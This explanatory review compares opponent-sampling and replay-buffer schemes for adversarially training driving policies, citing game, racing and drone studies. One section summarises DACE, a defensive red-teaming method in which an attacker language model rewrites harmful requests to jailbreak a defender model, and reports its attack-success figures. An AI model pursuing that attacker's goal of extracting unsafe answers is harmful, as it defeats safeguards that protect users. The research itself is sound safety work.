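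Concentrating on hard opponents can weaken a policy against easy ones. *AgilePE* compared equal and prioritised sampling of opponents for its pursuer and evader drones. By the last round, the pursuer trained with prioritised sampling kept a scripted evader in view 88% of the time, against 81% for the one trained with equal sampling. But the evader trained with prioritised sampling did worse, as a scripted pursuer kept it in view 30% of the time, against 5% for the one trained with equal sampling. The paper calls agents trained with prioritised sampling "slightly more vulnerable" to simple scripted opponents, which seems an understatement for the evader. It also describes the weighting inconsistently, in one place as favouring opponents that the agent fails against and in another as favouring those it usually beats. For a driving policy, it is probably safest to reserve a fixed share of drives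 for ordinary traffic, outside the weighting.

### When no driver could have survived

In a board game, unlike in driving, a success rate near zero means that a much better policy than the learner's exists, provided both players have the same options or swap sides between games. The opponent's own policy, for example, would score 50% against itself. Hard opponents are therefore worth practising against.

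That assurance doesn't hold in traffic. The (1 − x)² rule would assign almost half of all drives to the fourth adversary in the table, which no driver can survive. The driving policy would learn nothing from those drives or, worse, learn the excessive caution that Mei and colleagues describe.

The x(1 − x) rule drops the impossible attack, but it would also drop a survivable attack that the driver has not yet learned to handle, since x is zero for both. The rule can also drop a survivable attack by chance. If the driver's true success rate is 0.1 and the developer estimates it from 20 drives, there is a 12% chance that all 20 end in a crash. The rule would then give that adversary no more drives, and nobody would discover the error without separate tests.

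Comparing the driver with another driver in the same scene helps to separate the two cases. *World Models as Adversaries* does this with regret:

regret = reference driver's score − current driver's score, under the same attack.

If the current driver and the reference driver both crash, the regret is zero. Suppose the reference driver survives the four adversaries in 95%, 80%, 60% and 0% of drives. The current driver's regrets are then 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. Allocating drives in proportion to regret would give the adversaries 6%, 35%, 59% and 0% of them, so the current driver would practice most against the hardest survivable attack and not at all against the impossible one.

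*World Models as Adversaries* uses a method similar to PFSP. In each scene, the method compares two attacks, one by a single vehicle and one by a pair, and gives extra weight to whichever leaves the driver further behind the reference. When the two attacks were weighted equally instead, the driver's score on a set of hard scenes from the nuPlan benchmark fell from 80.05 to 76.80, while its score on randomly chosen scenes hardly changed. This is some evidence from road driving that favouring hard attacks helps when the measure of difficulty accounts for what was possible.

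The result depends on the reference, which here is the driver as it was before adversarial training. An attack that defeats both that version and the current one is not counted, even if a better driver would survive it. A stronger reference, such as the rule-based expert that Mei and colleagues use, would miss fewer of these cases. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes another, earlier approach in which a teacher policy learns to create scenes that are challenging for a student driver but still solvable.

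### Racing against mixed opponents

Racing is the closest that league-style training has come to driving. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race cars in a realistic video game. They found that racing only against copies of itself prepared it badly for racing people. Unlike in chess or Go, one competitor's poor move in a race can get another penalised. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than Sophy would, and a Sophy car close behind would then hit the human's car and take a penalty.

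The team therefore mixed in policies from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained against the built-in drivers alone, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. Some skills also required opponents to behave in particular ways. For example, if the car ahead always keeps to the right, Sophy only learns to pass on the left, so the team scripted opponents that drove on either side.

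Sophy's team of four cars lost to four leading human players by 86–70 in July 2021 and won the rematch by 104–52 in October. Between the two events, Wurman and colleagues improved the training opponents, the training procedure, the network and the rewards, so the scores don't show how much the change in opponents contributed.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the choice of opponents better, although they raced quadrotor drones and not cars. Their method, league-play, draws opponents from two pools:

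- With probability 75%, they are earlier checkpoints of the learner. Training saves one every 100 iterations, about 55 in all. The chance of drawing the k-th checkpoint is proportional to k^0.9, so at the end the newest is about 37 times as likely as the oldest.
- Otherwise, they come from 20 fixed policies. Four of these trained alone for speed and ignore other drones. The other 16 come from independent learning, in which four drones train together, each with its own network.

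Despite its name, league-play has no exploiters and weights checkpoints by age rather than by results. The comparison covered 64,000 simulated races with four drones each.

| Training | Average lap | Result in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races |
| Independent learning | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes than training alone, but unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
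| Own checkpoints only | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race on average |
| League-play | 4.96 s | Highest completion of all methods |

Familiar opponents make a poor test. The drones that learned together almost never collided with their training partners, because each had settled on its own line around the track. When Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. Swapping adversaries between runs exposed the same overfitting in simulated robots.

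The advantage of league-play over training on checkpoints alone is less certain, because the mixed races included solo-trained and independently trained drones, which only league-play included in training. In races against copies of themselves, drones trained by either method had a completion rate of about 90% with four drones, the number used in training. League-play did better than checkpoints alone as more drones joined, but its completion rate still fell to 56% with eight. The fixed policies seem to help mainly in conditions that differ from training.

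The policy also worked on real drones at up to 22 m/s. In five one-on-one races against a five-time Swiss champion, the learned policy completed every race, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races between three learned drones and the champion, the learned drones completed 92% of the distance on average and the champion 58%. Nine races is a small sample, and Geles and colleagues observed that the champion often crashed while taking risks to catch up.

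All the learners had a reason to avoid collisions, since a crash reduced their reward and usually ended their race. Geles and colleagues did not train an opponent that tried to make others crash, so their study shows that varied opponents make a policy safer among competitors, but not that the policy could withstand such an opponent.

### What a league for traffic would need

Nobody appears to have trained a road-driving policy in a league with exploiters. The largest driving projects use plain self-play. In GIGAFLOW and GPUDrive, two simulators that run many traffic scenes in parallel, one policy learns to control all the vehicles, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). *DriveZero* (2026) used one policy for the driver and up to ten other vehicles, but found no consistent advantage over training the driver alone, even with twice as many updates. The closest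 road-driving study to a league is the motorway-merging experiment in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, which had no adversaries.

To suit driving, AlphaStar's design would need separate pools of saved drivers and saved adversaries, as AgilePE has for its pursuers and evaders, because a copy of the driver is ordinary traffic, not an adversary. In place of self-play games, the driver would face the newest adversary. A main exploiter would be an adversary that repeatedly restarts training against the current driver, and a league exploiter would be one that looks for attacks that defeat all the saved drivers. The driver's side needs no exploiters, because only the driver has to be robust in the end.

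The saved drivers would still be useful as easier opponents for the adversary. In AlphaStar, a main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games plays half of them against earlier main agents, chosen with weight x(1 − x), where x is its win rate against each one. Easier opponents matter even more in traffic, where an adversary facing a good driver may never see a crash to learn from. The 70% threshold for saving an exploiter would have to change, however, because an adversary that causes a crash in 70% of drives may well have found an unavoidable one, while one that succeeds in 5% may have found a serious fault that training could correct.

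Exploiters also have to drive plausibly. AlphaStar penalises its learners for departing from human play and resets exploiters to a network trained to imitate human play. The equivalent for traffic would be a model trained on recorded driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses such a model to reward human-like behaviour in self-play, though not for adversaries. A stronger reward for human-like driving would keep exploiters closer to real traffic but also rule out more attacks, as τ does in ADV-0.

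Vehicles can also attack together, which makes it hard to tell which of them deserves the reward. *World Models as Adversaries* allows up to two attackers and compares the driver's score U with and without each one:

credit for vehicle i = U(attack without i) − U(full attack).

Suppose the driver scores 0.9 in normal traffic, 0.85 if only the car in front brakes, 0.8 if only the car alongside blocks the next lane, and 0.3 if both happen. The braking car gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the blocking car gets 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55, although neither does much harm alone. A third car that does nothing gets zero, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced its behavior too. The method also adds a team credit, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and uses a second attacker only in scenes where it predicts that one will make the attack more harmful.

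Exploiters in a league, like members of other populations, could keep finding the same attack. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a goal to pursue, and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. For traffic, the goals could be manoeuvres such as braking in front of the policy's car or cutting in from the left.

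A main exploiter resembles a fresh adversary, but it can't replace one in the final test. The driver it attacks keeps changing while it trains, and its successful attacks become part of the driver's training. KataGo, for example, still lost most of its games to a new adversary after nine rounds of training.

The computing power required may explain why nobody has tried a full league. Each of AlphaStar's twelve learners used 32 specialised processors for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which tried to follow the design with less computing power, had five learners and generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The drone racers trained in about 27 hours on a single graphics card, not counting the training of the 20 fixed opponents, so a small team could train a league without exploiters.

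More rounds of training may not be worthwhile. *World Models as Adversaries* trained its adversary once, froze it and then trained the driver. All three runs finished without diverging, and the driver scored 80.05 on the hard nuPlan scenes. When both sides kept updating, one run in three failed, training took 2.35 times as much computing, and the score was 78.30. The comparison didn't include stored opponents or exploiters, the parts of a league meant to steady repeated training. It also measured performance on benchmark scenes, so it can't show which driver would hold up better against a new adversary.

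## Replay buffers of earlier adversaries

The simplest part of a league is its buffer of old opponents, which a developer can add to the RARL loop without also adding exploiters or a population. During the driver's turn, some drives use the current adversary and others use material from earlier rounds. How well this protects old skills depends on what the buffer holds.

| Stored item | What happens when the driver has changed | What it preserves |
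|---|---|---|
| Adversary policy | It reacts to the new driver | The attack as a strategy |
| Recorded adversarial trajectory | It follows the same path as before | One instance of the attack |
| Transition | The driver learns from it without driving the scene again | One time step of an earlier drive |
| The driver's own recent trajectories | They help a new attack to hit | The driver's habits, but no attack |

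A saved policy still observes the road, so it can delay a cut-in if the new driver is slower than the old one. A recorded trajectory is fixed, so it can become trivial or unsurvivable when the driver changes. Suppose the recorded car cuts in after four seconds, 5 metres ahead of a driver doing 30 m/s. A new driver that starts from the same place at 27 m/s is 12 metres further back by then, so the recorded car cuts in a harmless 17 metres ahead. At 32 m/s the new driver would be alongside, and the recorded car would steer into its side.

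An attack that misses also makes the records misleading, because it is logged as a safe drive. A rule that favours difficult attacks will then replay this one less often, even if the driver has lost the skill that used to defeat it.

Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 learn from data that earlier versions of the policy collected. They keep a large buffer of transitions, each of which records the state, the driver's action, the reward and the next state. The buffer keeps old emergencies in the training data, but the driver never has to drive through them again, and the stored next states may reflect traffic behaviour that has since changed. The adversary uses stored trajectories of the driver, such as those in ADV-0's queue, but these give the driver no old attacks to practise on.

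### Saving, sampling and evicting

A basic replay scheme for adversary policies has four steps:

1. After each adversary turn, save a frozen copy, provided that some reference driver can survive it.
2. At the start of each drive in the driver's turn, choose between the current adversary, ordinary traffic and the buffer, with fixed probabilities. If the choice is the buffer, draw one saved adversary.
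3. After the drive, update that adversary's record of successes and failures.
4. When the buffer is full, remove one adversary to make room.

A buffer of 50 that always removes the oldest adversary covers only the last 50 rounds, so it won't help against an attack that returns after 60. Removing one at random, as reservoir sampling does, keeps some adversaries from every period. Removing the one that the driver survives most often saves practice time, but the developer won't see if the driver later forgets how to handle it, unless they keep the removed copies for occasional tests.

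If every drive uses an adversary sampled uniformly from 50 saved ones, each gets 2% of the drives. If half of all drives instead go to the current adversary and a tenth to ordinary traffic, each saved adversary gets 0.8%, and a batch of 100 drives has a 45% chance of missing any particular one. Near-copies also skew the drives toward the behavior they share. If 45 of the 50 brake hard and only one cuts in from the left, hard braking gets 36% of the drives and the cut-in still gets 0.8%.

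A small share of old cases can be enough to undo forgetting. In the two-weight braking example, training with 2% old cases reaches the right weights, although the last of the error shrinks about 19 times more slowly than with an equal split. But a small share doesn't stop the cycling in the gap game. If the current adversary cuts in and 20% of drives come from the buffer, at most 20% involve braking. That is below the threshold of 5/13 (about 38%) at which the long gap becomes the better choice, so the four-step loop continues.

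Reserving drives for the current adversary matters because uniform sampling gives older adversaries more drives in total. If each driver turn has 1,000 drives, split equally among all the adversaries so far, then by the end of round 50 the driver has faced the round 1 adversary in about 4,500 drives, the round 25 adversary in about 720, and the newest in only 20.

### From the hall of fame to OpenAI Five

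Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame to evolutionary computing in 1997. The best individual of each generation joins a permanent collection, and later generations compete against a sample from it as well as against current opponents. Cliff and Miller had used old opponents to measure progress, whereas the hall of fame uses them for selection.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested how far back such a sample should reach. They trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in contests such as sumo wrestling. When two ants raced for opposite goals and each trained only against the other's latest version, one got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was more stable when opponents were drawn at random from older versions.

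In the sumo contest, the team trained four agents, each with a different sampling window, and had them fight one another at many points in training. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining bouts were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
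| Newest fifth of all versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Agents trained against only the latest version of their opponent won the fewest bouts with both the ant and humanoid bodies, but the best window differed between the two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. A traffic adversary from the first rounds of training is probably more like the untrained humanoid. The bouts tested agents against other trainees rather than their own past opponents, so they don't show how much training against older versions reduced forgetting.

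In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team battle game, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. The past versions were included so that it wouldn't forget how to face a variety of opponents while learning to beat its immediate predecessor. A copy of the current version joined the pool of past opponents every ten iterations.

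Each of the N past versions has a quality score q, and the chance pᵢ of drawing version i is proportional to the exponential of its score. A new copy starts with the highest score in the pool. When the current agent beats version i, the score changes to

qᵢ − 0.01/(N · pᵢ).

When the agent loses, the score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ cancels out how often each version plays, so on average a version's score falls in proportion to the agent's win rate against it.

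Scores never rise, but an opponent that the agent has forgotten how to beat can still gradually be replayed more often, because its score stops falling while the others continue to fall. With 50 stored versions and an agent that always beats the other 49, the forgotten version's weight relative to theirs grows 2.7-fold in about 5,000 replay games. If replay makes up 20% of games, that takes about 25,000 games in total, which could be a large part of a driving project's budget.

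### CAT: storing the driver's behaviour

CAT, the source of attacks in several of the driving comparisons above, stores only the driver's own behaviour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, used 500 recorded Waymo scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing. For each scene, the buffer holds the driver's last five runs. When the scene comes up again, CAT builds a new attack:

1. A frozen prediction network proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle, each with a probability based on normal traffic.
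2. CAT compares every path with each of the five stored runs. If the two vehicles would collide at time step k, the pair scores 0.99ᵏ, and otherwise zero.
3. CAT adds up each path's five scores, weighted by how likely the policy was to produce each run, and multiplies the sum by the path's own probability.
4. The vehicle follows the path with the highest total, the driver learns from the drive, and the new run joins the buffer.

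CAT discards each attack after use, so the driving policy may not train against it again. But CAT's prediction network stays fixed during training, so if the policy becomes vulnerable to a certain cut-in again, CAT can find a similar one. An adversary that is trained alongside the policy may have forgotten how to produce that cut-in by then.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of storing more runs by attacking three fixed controllers. Going from one stored run to five raised the attack success rate from 71% to 86% against cars that followed the intelligent driver model, and from 62% to 69% against a trained policy. The rate stayed at 91% against a car that replayed its recorded path. Generating an attack took 3.34 seconds with five runs, compared with 0.66 seconds with one. This comparison shows how the buffer affects the attacks, but not how it affects a driver trained with them.

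A second comparison is relevant to stale attacks. One driver trained on attacks that CAT had generated beforehand against the recorded path of the car the driver replaced, while another trained on attacks that CAT regenerated throughout training.

| Training | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate under CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks generated beforehand | 17.2% | 37.0% |
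| Attacks regenerated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% |

Fixed attacks helped, but regenerated ones helped about twice as much. The last column is biased toward the regenerated attacks because the same method produced the test attacks, but the ranking is the same on recorded traffic. The fixed attacks were never aimed at any version of the driver, so attacks saved from recent rounds might do better.

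### A mixed library of scenes

AlignADV, the method of Mei and colleagues, stores attacks. Its library keeps 382 recorded scenes permanently, plus up to five adversarial variants of each, and deletes the oldest variant when a sixth arrives. AlignADV draws each scene with probability proportional to 1 minus the driver's predicted chance of success, and re-estimates that chance every 25,000 steps in a run of one million.

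Mei and colleagues tune the generator before training so that unsolvable scenes do not dominate the sampling. This tuning raised the share of attacks that their rule-based expert could survive from 96.05% to 99.87%.

The library keeps old attacks for less time than its size suggests. The chance that AlignADV turns the chosen scene into a new attack rises from zero to 90% by the middle of training, so after that only a tenth of drives replay a stored scene unchanged. With drives of nine seconds or less and ten steps per second, new variants would replace all the old ones within about 190,000 steps on average, or a fifth of the run. The recorded scenes stay in the library throughout, so it protects better against forgetting ordinary driving than against forgetting early attacks.

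Mei and colleagues compared four ways of choosing scenes, all with the same tuned generator.

| Choice of scene | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| By a fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| By the driver's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% |
| By predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Choosing by past results was no better than choosing at random. Mei and colleagues argue that such records lag behind a driver that keeps changing, which would also be a problem for the success counts in a replay buffer. Their predictor classified only 73% of outcomes correctly, but of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did. The advantage in adversarial traffic is small compared with the variation between runs.

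None of these comparisons removed the stored variants, so they show only the value of choosing well among them. No driving study appears to have compared alternating training with and without a buffer of earlier adversaries.

### DACE: a replay rule with success counts

The most direct test of stored attacks comes from language-model safety. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker and a defender, both language models. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get an unsafe answer, and the defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless requests. Each side trains for 15 steps at a time, over ten rounds.

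The buffer holds the text of successful attacks, each with a success count s and a failure count f:

1. A new successful attack enters with s = 1 and f = 0.
2. At the start of each round, both counts of every stored attack shrink to 90% of their value, so old evidence gradually loses weight.
3. At each defender step, the system draws a random number for every stored attack from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. It replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws, alongside 64 new ones.
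4. The defender answers each attack four times. If any answer to a replayed attack is unsafe, s rises by 1, and otherwise f rises by 1.
5. The system deletes a replayed attack if its estimated threat, (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), is below 0.45 and s + f is above 2.

The random draws, a technique called Thompson sampling, favour attacks that usually succeed but sometimes pick ones whose success rate is uncertain. Shrinking the counts increases that uncertainty, so an attack that used to fail becomes more likely to be tested again if the defender hasn't faced it for several rounds.

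A new attack starts with an estimated threat of 2/3. If all four answers in its first replay are safe, the estimate falls to 2/4 and the attack stays in the buffer. After a second safe replay, the estimate is 2/5, the counts add up to 3, and the system deletes the attack. These figures ignore the shrinking between rounds. The buffer never holds more than 4,000 attacks.

Yu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing each run's final defender on 4,000 attacks that the same run had stored around a given training step. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

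| Training | Attacks from step 100 | From step 200 | From step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replay | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Without replay | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked best, as one would expect from forgetting, whereas with replay an attack's age made almost no difference. The defender with replay also did better on WildJailbreak, a separate set of attacks, of which 6.8% succeeded, compared with 16.0% for the defender without replay. It also complied with more harmless requests (94% against 90%), so it wasn't safer just because it refused everything. One model could evidently do all of this, which suggests that the other defender's losses came mostly from forgetting rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

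These results come from one run per setting. Replay also gave the defender 96 attacks per step instead of 64, so some of the improvement may come from extra training. A run with 96 new attacks per step would have separated the two effects.

The stored attacks also need to be varied. DACE rewards its attacker for spreading attacks over 120 combinations of topic and style. Adding replay to an earlier method that had neither this reward nor the categories lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak only from 19.8% to 17.8%.

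### What would carry over to traffic

The counts, their decay and the random draws would work unchanged for saved driving adversaries. The counts might be more reliable, since a simulator detects a crash directly, whereas DACE needs another language model to judge each answer. When two independent judges scored the same defender on WildJailbreak, the success rate was 25.7% instead of 6.8%. A developer could also keep the categories, sorting attacks by manoeuvre and type of road, and divide the replay drives among the categories first so that 45 versions of hard braking don't crowd out a rare attack.

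Three parts of DACE would need changes for driving, including its buffer. Every harmful request in that buffer has a safe answer, because the defender can always refuse. In traffic, some crashes are unavoidable and would take up replay drives indefinitely, so the buffer would need the survival test from the basic scheme.

Recorded trajectories can also miss the driver, unlike DACE's text attacks. A developer could store the type of manoeuvre instead of the exact path, and use a method such as CAT to aim it again at the driver's latest runs.

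Finally, the deletion rule discards attacks too quickly when they cause crashes only rarely. Suppose an old attack still causes a crash in 5% of drives, which is a serious fault for a car. The chance of eight safe drives in a row, enough for two safe replays, is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the rule would usually delete the attack after two replays. More drives per replay or a much lower threshold would fix this but require more simulation.

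### Memory, computing and slower adaptation

Storage is rarely the main constraint. A small adversary network with 80,000 parameters takes about 0.3 megabytes, so a thousand saved policies fit easily on a laptop. A recorded path of 80 positions and headings takes about one kilobyte. Policies that work from camera images are much larger, and running many different networks in parallel is slower than running one.

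Simulation is the larger burden. A developer can add replay drives to the existing ones, as DACE does. Its 32 replayed attacks increase the defender's work by half and the work of a whole round by about a quarter. A developer can instead keep the number of drives fixed and use some of them for old adversaries, but the driver then adapts more slowly to the current one. If 40% of drives go to replay, the driver needs 1.67 times as many drives to get the same practice against the current adversary. If 20% do, it needs 1.25 times as many.

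Stale attacks make this worse, because the driver learns little about surviving an old attack when that attack misses. A sensible replay share therefore depends on how much the driver is forgetting. A developer could start with a small share, test each new driver against a sample of old adversaries, and increase the share only if the scores fall. If they keep falling with a larger share, a joint-training test can show whether forgetting is the cause.
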